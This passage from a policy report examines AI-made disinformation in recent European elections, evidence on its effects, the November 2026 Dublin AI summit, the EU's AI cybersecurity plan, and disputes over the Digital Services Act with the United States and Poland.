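A campaign can also try to keep people from voting. A voter who stays home changes the gap between two candidates by one vote, while one who switches sides changes it by two, but a lie about the election itself may be easier to believe than an argument for the other candidate. A deepfake in Ireland's 2025 presidential election was meant to keep voters home by showing Catherine Connolly saying that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled. Vijay Rangarajan, the head of Britain's Electoral Commission, said that a similar video in a British election would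 "move a significant amount of votes", Ball reported. Connolly won in a landslide, so the Irish result is little evidence for or against his claim.

Rangarajan's organisation is building an AI system that should alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours after they appear. That would leave candidates enough time to issue a denial even on the day before a vote. Most candidates can reach the news media quickly, and a claim that the election has been cancelled is easy to disprove.

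### AI in recent European elections

Slovakia's election of September 2023 is the most often cited case. Two days before the vote, a fake audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. His party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by five points. That margin supports the argument Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik made in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that the recording cannot explain the result on its own. They noted that many Slovaks already distrusted the institutions and that politicians themselves spread false claims.

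The 2024 elections produced fewer deepfakes than many people had feared. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 pieces of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British campaign, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. He found no sign that they had changed a result. Such counts leave out private messages and fakes that nobody has recognised. Image and video generators have also improved considerably since.

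Parties and their members have also used AI openly or with little concealment. In October 2025 two members of the Dutch parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right PVV turned out to be running a Facebook page with AI-made pictures of a rival, Frans Timmermans. Some comments under the pictures contained death threats, and Wilders apologised. The PVV finished second by less than 0.3 percentage points. The affair may have lost the party votes as well as won it some, and the result cannot show which effect was larger.

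The most recent evidence comes from Spain, where AI-made videos and fake polls targeted candidates on all sides before the vote on 29 November 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab. But the most common subject was electoral fraud, which accounted for a quarter of the disinformation that an alliance of fact-checkers debunked. Rumours about rigged counts and manipulated voter lists can be made and spread without AI. They can also do damage without favouring any candidate, because they cast doubt on whether the result should be accepted.

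EU data on foreign manipulation describe activity better than effects. In its report for 2024, the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, analysed 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) involving about 38,000 channels, such as accounts and websites. X accounted for 88% of the activity it detected. That share depends on where analysts look and what data the platforms let them see, so it may miss activity on other platforms, such as TikTok. It also doesn't measure how many real people saw the material.

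### Why the danger may be overstated

Sceptics have a good case, based partly on research that predates generative AI. People usually have firm party loyalties that campaigns struggle to change. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on American political adverts and found that an advert shifted the intended vote by 0.7 percentage points on average. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits and phone calls, and put the average persuasive effect in general elections at zero.

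In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay add that AI mainly makes false material cheaper to produce, but production cost was never the main obstacle. People who want to believe the worst about a politician could already find plenty of false material. A propagandist's scarcest resource is attention, and additional videos compete for the same viewing hours. AI could even make attention harder to get, because honest campaigns, entertainers and advertisers are producing more videos too.

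Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from elections in 2024 and judged that half had no deceptive intent. Some of these were satire, and others helped candidates translate their speeches. In many of the deceptive cases, cheap editing or a false caption could have served the same purpose. Videogate fits this pattern, since its most damaging scenes showed real people.

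If voters respond more to trusted politicians and familiar media than to anonymous videos, as this argument holds, the eight states can expect stricter AI rules to have only a small effect on elections. Constant warnings could also do harm by persuading people that they can't believe anything they see, or that foreigners must be behind any result they dislike.

### Cost, scale and trust

The sceptics' evidence is strongest on single videos and adverts, and weaker on conversations. A chatbot can talk to thousands of undecided voters at once, in any EU language, and answer their objections, whereas a human volunteer can talk to only one voter at a time. A foreign service that once had to hire and train good Greek or Romanian speakers now needs far fewer of them.

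Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla, Quan Le and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one American voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of getting the voter to take part, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. They also found that traditional methods are much easier to expand, because few people want to chat with a political bot. The modest savings and limited scale support the sceptics for now. That would change if operators found a cheap way to start the conversations, which swarms of fake users might provide.

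At those prices, winning over the roughly 1,350 Romanian voters needed to swap second and third place in 2024 would have cost between $65,000 and $100,000. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies American costs to Romania and no operator could have known in advance that so few votes would matter. But the sum is small for a state, and well below the $879,000 that prosecutors say Georgescu's sponsor paid in bribes. A state could interfere in many elections and accept having no effect in most of them.

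Defenders of stricter rules also argue that manipulation can succeed by damaging confidence in elections, even if it doesn't change anyone's vote. They can point to the fraud stories in Spain and the continuing dispute over Romania's annulled election.

Fakes can also help politicians who have something to hide. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. This worked for written reports but hardly at all for videos. That difference may disappear as voters learn how convincing fake videos have become.

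Loss of trust is harder to measure than votes and has many causes besides AI, but it weakens the case for focusing on how a fake affects one candidate's vote share. The draft guidelines' 30-day reports could help if platforms had to state how many people saw a fake before and after its removal. An electoral authority could then tell the public that a video had reached, for example, 2% of voters rather than 60%, which would help counter both manipulation and exaggerated claims about it.

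## The Dublin summit and the case against stricter rules

After EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, their announcements were mostly about investment. The eight states are asking for stricter supervision while many governments and companies want fewer digital rules and the US government is openly fighting the existing ones.

### What the leaders discussed

António Costa, their chair, wrote on X that the focus would be "how the EU can strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty", along with international cooperation on governing AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Sovereignty here means having European chips, data centres and AI models instead of depending on foreign ones. Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*, describes a two-part agenda that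 covered Europe's place in the AI industry first and risks, safety, security and governance second.

The leaders invited a guest for each part. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, the French developer of language models. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The leaders planned to talk with Mensch about Europe's position in the global industry and with Hinton about safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). They also discussed the war in Ukraine.

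Before the talks, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the agenda as "competitiveness first", and the outcome fits that description. Costa asked for faster adoption of AI and more public and private investment. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that seven planned "gigafactories", very large data centres with advanced processors, should mobilise about €30 billion. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported her saying that Europe's wider technological sovereignty would need €500 billion or more in investment. According to Stanciuc, the gigafactories are late, partly because governments disagree about how much the EU's 2028–2034 budget should spend on competitiveness.

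Costa also stressed supervision and international cooperation, and the leaders discussed safety and public trust. But neither Xinhua nor EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) reported any decision on elections, platform algorithms or impersonation. This is at most a mild rebuff to the eight states, because informal meetings normally adopt no formal conclusions. The Commission can also issue election guidelines without the leaders, whereas only they can settle a dispute over hundreds of billions of euros.

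### From Dublin to February 2027

The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, according to EconoTimes. Costa also wants the effects of AI on society to be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit in 2027. The February meeting is about two months before France elects a president. That leaves too little time to pass a new law before the vote, but the leaders could still press the Commission and the platforms on existing duties.

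AI was not on the published agenda of the special summit on 26 and 27 November. The European Council (2026) listed the long-term budget, money for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank. The invitation letter from Costa (2026), *Special European Council of 26-27 November 2026*, concentrated on the first two. The budget affects AI because Costa expects a new European Competitiveness Fund to pay for much of the investment in it, but the agenda gave the eight states little opportunity to have the summit adopt a sentence on malicious use.

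The Commission can answer a non-paper privately or not at all, so public silence would be weak evidence of its view. Its draft election guidelines already include tests of recommender systems and channels for reporting impersonation. Costa raised AI again in a speech in Brussels in early December, saying that it would "redefine Europe's social model" and warning of the consequences for jobs and democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026).

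### Attacks on computer systems

The leaders also had to consider the malicious use of AI in cyberattacks. On 22 October the Commission detected a large cyberattack on its own systems, which it confirmed four days later. The Cyprus News Agency reported on 19 November that the Commission's spokesperson had described the attack as a campaign based on AI. The leaders met after the attack but before that report.

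In the days before the summit, hackers interfered with supermarket refrigeration across Europe, including at 13 Irish shops. Bomb threats in the same period disrupted Ryanair flights and led to the evacuation of Irish schools, and the national broadcaster, RTÉ, took its live radio off the air for more than an hour, Carolan reported. The Irish government suspected "a co-ordinated campaign of disruption" behind the threats to the media. Rules on AI would cover only some of these incidents, because people can email bomb threats without it.

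The European Commission had set out its response to AI-assisted hacking in July, in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan starts from the fact that advanced models can find software weaknesses quickly and with little human help. Only a few models have the strongest abilities so far, but freely available ones are catching up, so criminals will probably obtain similar tools.

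Repair is the slowest step in defending software, because someone has to report the weakness, the manufacturer has to write an update, and every user has to install it. If attackers using AI can exploit a newly published weakness within one day, and a hospital installs updates every 30 days, the hospital may be exposed for up to 29 days. Defenders can use AI to find the weakness sooner, but the hospital remains exposed until it installs the update.

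| Main measure in the plan | Planned for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency | From the third quarter of 2026 | Help organisations protect themselves and use AI safely |
| Blueprint for access to advanced models | End of 2026 | Help European defenders obtain models that providers restrict |
| Secure testing platform | End of 2026 | Try out AI defences without endangering real infrastructure |
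| Campaign for critical open-source software | End of 2026 | Match volunteer-run projects with sponsors who can help repair them |
| EU capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 | Test models independently, including for hacking abilities |

The blueprint shows why security and sovereignty are now closely linked. Foreign companies decide who may use the most capable models, often by unpublished criteria. The Commission therefore wants a plan in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. It argues that Europe would otherwise remain dependent on systems that others can "suddenly switch off".

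The plan adds few duties for companies, and the blueprint expressly adds none for AI providers. It relies on the AI Act for enforcement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about the most advanced general-purpose models, evaluate them, and order providers to reduce serious risks. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. Because the plan mainly offers money, expertise and access, it is easier to reconcile with the competitiveness agenda than a new duty on platforms would be, but it does little about fake candidates or manipulated feeds.

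### The case for fewer digital rules

Supporters of simpler rules argue that Europe regulates technologies it does not produce. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The group, which included Mensch, the leaders' guest in Dublin, complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation.

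Many governments agree at least in part. The European Council made simplification a priority in its conclusions on competitiveness in late 2025, and Ireland has made it central to its presidency's programme, according to Carolan. When Cyprus chaired the Council, it called simpler AI rules "essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty" in *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* and said they would bring greater legal certainty. Cyprus can support both simpler rules for developers and stricter supervision of platforms, but it will have to explain the boundary between the two to other governments.

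The argument about costs is strongest for small companies. If meeting a new rule costs €200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of €2 million, but 0.001% for one with sales of €20 billion. A rule aimed at a large American company can therefore do more harm to a smaller European rival that also has to follow it. Uncertainty adds to the cost. While standards are unfinished, as they are for marking AI content, a company may have to pay lawyers or postpone a product.

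On 30 November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China in AI, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Anyone who takes that deadline seriously will want officials and companies to spend those months building AI rather than negotiating another law that could take as long as the DSA.

This argument is stronger against some of the eight states' possible remedies than against others. The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to the largest services, so a demand to test TikTok's recommender system costs a start-up in Nicosia nothing. A new marking or labelling duty for every AI provider would impose costs on start-ups. Lawmakers can limit the burden with thresholds and lower fines, as they did in the AI Act, although a threshold also leaves small but harmful services under lighter rules.

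Regulation is also only one reason Europe is behind. According to EconoTimes, a note prepared for the Dublin meeting pointed to Europe's dependence on foreign computing power, chips, cloud services and advanced models, and said European investors had not matched some of the large, risky investments that foreign investors make. Weaker supervision of recommender systems would not give Europe more data centres. Simpler rules may attract some investment, but there is little reason to expect that from dropping election duties for platforms.

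Some governments see sovereignty as a reason for tougher intervention. According to EU DisinfoLab, Germany and Austria have called for TikTok to sell its European business to EU owners, citing data protection and democracy. Investors are reportedly ready to pay €25 billion for a majority stake, but TikTok has dismissed the idea. New owners might share less data with China, but they would have the same commercial reason to rank videos by engagement. At a meeting in Dublin in September 2026, EU countries said they did not want to fall behind in using AI but still wanted robust regulation to manage its risks, according to Jornal Económico's *UE não quer ficar para trás na IA, mas com regulamentação robusta* (2026). Most governments seem to want both, which leaves the difficult choices to negotiations over individual rules.

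### The American charge of censorship

The US government objects to the DSA on free-speech and trade grounds. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in December 2025 that European "ideologues" had organised efforts to "coerce American platforms to punish American viewpoints they oppose". In a speech in Munich in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance attacked the annulment of Romania's election. He argued that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, it "wasn't very strong to begin with".

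The most detailed case against stricter rules is *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, a July 2025 report by the Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee. It argues that the threat of large fines makes platforms remove lawful political speech, and that this affects Americans because platforms often use the same rules worldwide. In one of its examples, a Commission workshop exercise treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The phrase accompanied a picture of a woman in a hijab labelled as a terrorist. That context makes the example less extreme than the phrase alone suggests, but American law would generally protect the whole post.

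Part of this dispute is about national laws. The US constitution protects much speech that European countries punish, such as Holocaust denial. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU laws and national laws, so repealing it would not legalise Holocaust denial in Germany.

The Commission usually replies that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms of service. This shows that officials rarely order removals, but it does not answer the committee's main point, because a company may tighten its terms to avoid trouble with the Commission. The DSA requires very large platforms to reduce risks to civic discourse, and lawful posts can contribute to those risks. Outsiders would need to know why a platform changed its rules to settle the matter, which is an argument for publishing more of the Commission's correspondence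 with the companies.

The charge is weaker against the fine on X, because the Commission's findings did not require X to remove any particular opinions. The United States also regulates removal, for example with its 48-hour limit for intimate images, so the two governments agree that platforms should sometimes have to remove content. They disagree most about political speech and about who should judge it.

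The worldwide effect is a reasonable concern. Under the DSA, authorities should limit orders against illegal content to the territory where they are necessary, and a platform can hide a post in Germany while leaving it visible in Texas. But separate rules for every country cost money, so a company may respond to European law by choosing to apply the strictest version everywhere, even where the law does not require it.

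On trade, the US government argues that EU rules and fines amount to a charge on successful American companies. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to such measures. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets. Defenders of the DSA answer that its threshold depends on a service's number of users, not its nationality. The Commission has also designated Chinese services such as TikTok and Temu and European ones such as Zalando and Booking.com. Still, American companies run most of the largest platforms, so a neutral threshold affects them most often.

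In December 2025 the United States also acted against individuals, barring five Europeans from entering the country. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner in charge of the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later counted Grok's sexualised images. Such measures can discourage researchers who travel to the United States or depend on American partners, even if the EU changes no law.

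It is hard to tell how much American pressure has slowed enforcement. The Commission fined X despite it, and it cannot be the only cause of delay, because the slow Romanian election case concerns TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese.

### The dispute over a conference in Vilnius

A disinformation conference is a clearer example of an EU body giving way. EU DisinfoLab brought together 650 people from research, media, companies and governments in Vilnius on 7 and 8 October 2026. One panel was titled "US as a FIMI threat: acknowledge, adapt, push back", which applied the EU's own term for foreign manipulation to an ally.

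The US State Department asked EU member states and Canada to withdraw their support and pressed the organisers to change the programme, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (2026). Several sponsors removed their logos at the last minute. Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US pressure* (2026) reported that the EU's diplomatic service withdrew its backing, which angered campaign groups and members of the European Parliament. The French government and Go Vilnius, the city's development agency, remained sponsors.

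The diplomatic service had a defensible reason to be careful. It speaks for 27 governments, many of which depend on the United States for their defence, and its logo on a programme can look like an endorsement of the contents. The American complaint is also easy to understand, since few governments would welcome being called a threat on a panel sponsored by an ally's diplomats.

The withdrawal is harder to defend because the programme had been public for months, so the service could have raised its concerns or declined to sponsor the event much earlier. The open letter published by the European Partnership for Democracy also argues that sponsors do not have to agree with every speaker, and that independent conferences should not have to reflect the EU's official line. Its signatories include MedDMO, the network that investigated videogate. The signatories have an interest in the outcome because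 many rely on public funding for similar work, but the French government's decision to stay supports their view that a sponsor could have resisted.

The signatories asked the European Parliament to adopt a resolution against pressure on such debates from any foreign country. The affair suggests that the eight states may have trouble getting the evidence they will need. Governments rely on outside researchers to find fake networks, and those researchers will be less useful if they have to avoid a subject whenever a powerful government objects.

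### Fear of state control

Some critics who do not share the US government's aims also distrust official influence over debate. They worry that an authority with power over platforms may use that power against protest or opposition, even if its present leaders mean well.

Breton gave them two examples. During riots in France in July 2023, he said the EU could ban platforms that failed to remove calls for revolt. More than 60 civil-society groups asked him to clarify this, and he replied that the DSA does not permit arbitrary blocking. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, he wrote to Musk warning about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said he had not agreed the timing or wording with von der Leyen. Neither episode led to a ban, but a public warning from the official in charge of enforcement can affect a company even without a formal decision.

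Digital-rights groups, including EDRi, also criticised the DSA's crisis mechanism when lawmakers added it in 2022. If there is a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can, on the recommendation of the national authorities, require very large platforms to assess their role and take measures for up to three months. The groups feared that the term "crisis" was too vague and gave the Commission too much power. Their criticism differs from the American demand for weaker rules, because many of them support the DSA as a whole and want the Commission to enforce it more firmly.

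Research on excessive removal partly supports the wider concern. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a research centre, examined deleted comments from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Depending on the sample, between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal. But the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and platforms may remove legal insults or spam under their own rules. The figures therefore do not show that the DSA caused the deletions.

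The DSA contains several protections against abuse. It forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users. Only a court can temporarily block access to a service, as a last resort and under strict conditions. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post, and the user can complain to the platform, go to an independent dispute body or sue. These rights are less useful when a recommender system shows a post to fewer people instead of the platform openly removing it, because the user may never notice, although the DSA requires platforms to explain such restrictions too.

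A remaining weakness is that the Commission, which is run by politicians, both proposes digital laws and punishes breaches of them. The EU's courts can overturn its decisions, but usually only years later. An independent enforcement agency would partly solve this, but it would take time to create, and a regulator free of political control can be harder for voters to hold to account. In the meantime, rules on fake accounts and disclosure are safer than rules on false opinions, because officials can apply them without deciding which side of a political argument is right.

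### Poland's veto

Each member state must give a national authority the powers to enforce the DSA. Poland's parliament passed a bill to do this, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026 over fears of state control. The dispute was still in the news in early December, when EU DisinfoLab listed the veto among its main topics.

The bill would have let officials order platforms to block content connected with certain crimes, such as threats and the sexual exploitation of children. Nawrocki objected that an official who answers to the government would decide what people may publish, and compared this to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. He said he supported protecting children but wanted judges to make such decisions. Under the bill, authors could have challenged a blocking order in court, but they would have had to do so themselves and within a short time.

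Supporters of the bill replied that courts are too slow when a threat or an abusive image is spreading, and that judges would still make the final decision. This was a good argument for blocking images of child abuse, which are rarely lawful. It was weaker for blocking posts whose legality depends on context, because a wrongly blocked post about an election may be worthless by the time a court restores it.

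The DSA regulates how authorities word and send blocking orders but does not require a state to give officials the power to issue them. Poland could therefore pass a narrower law that appoints and empowers its regulator and leaves blocking to the courts. That would answer Nawrocki's main objection, though the government would have to give up the faster procedure it wanted.

The Commission oversees the largest platforms itself, so TikTok and X remain under supervision despite the veto. But the veto leaves Poland without a regulator that has full powers, so Polish users have a weaker route for complaints and the country cannot properly supervise smaller platforms based there.

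In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Poland, Spain, Portugal, Czechia and Cyprus to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the DSA properly. Cyprus had named an authority but had not given it all the powers it needed. Opponents of the non-paper can fairly ask why a government that was late in applying the existing rules now wants stricter ones. Cyprus can reply that the Commission is the main supervisor of the largest platforms, but its national authority still has to handle local complaints during an election. Poland has the more urgent deadline because it elects a new parliament in autumn 2027.
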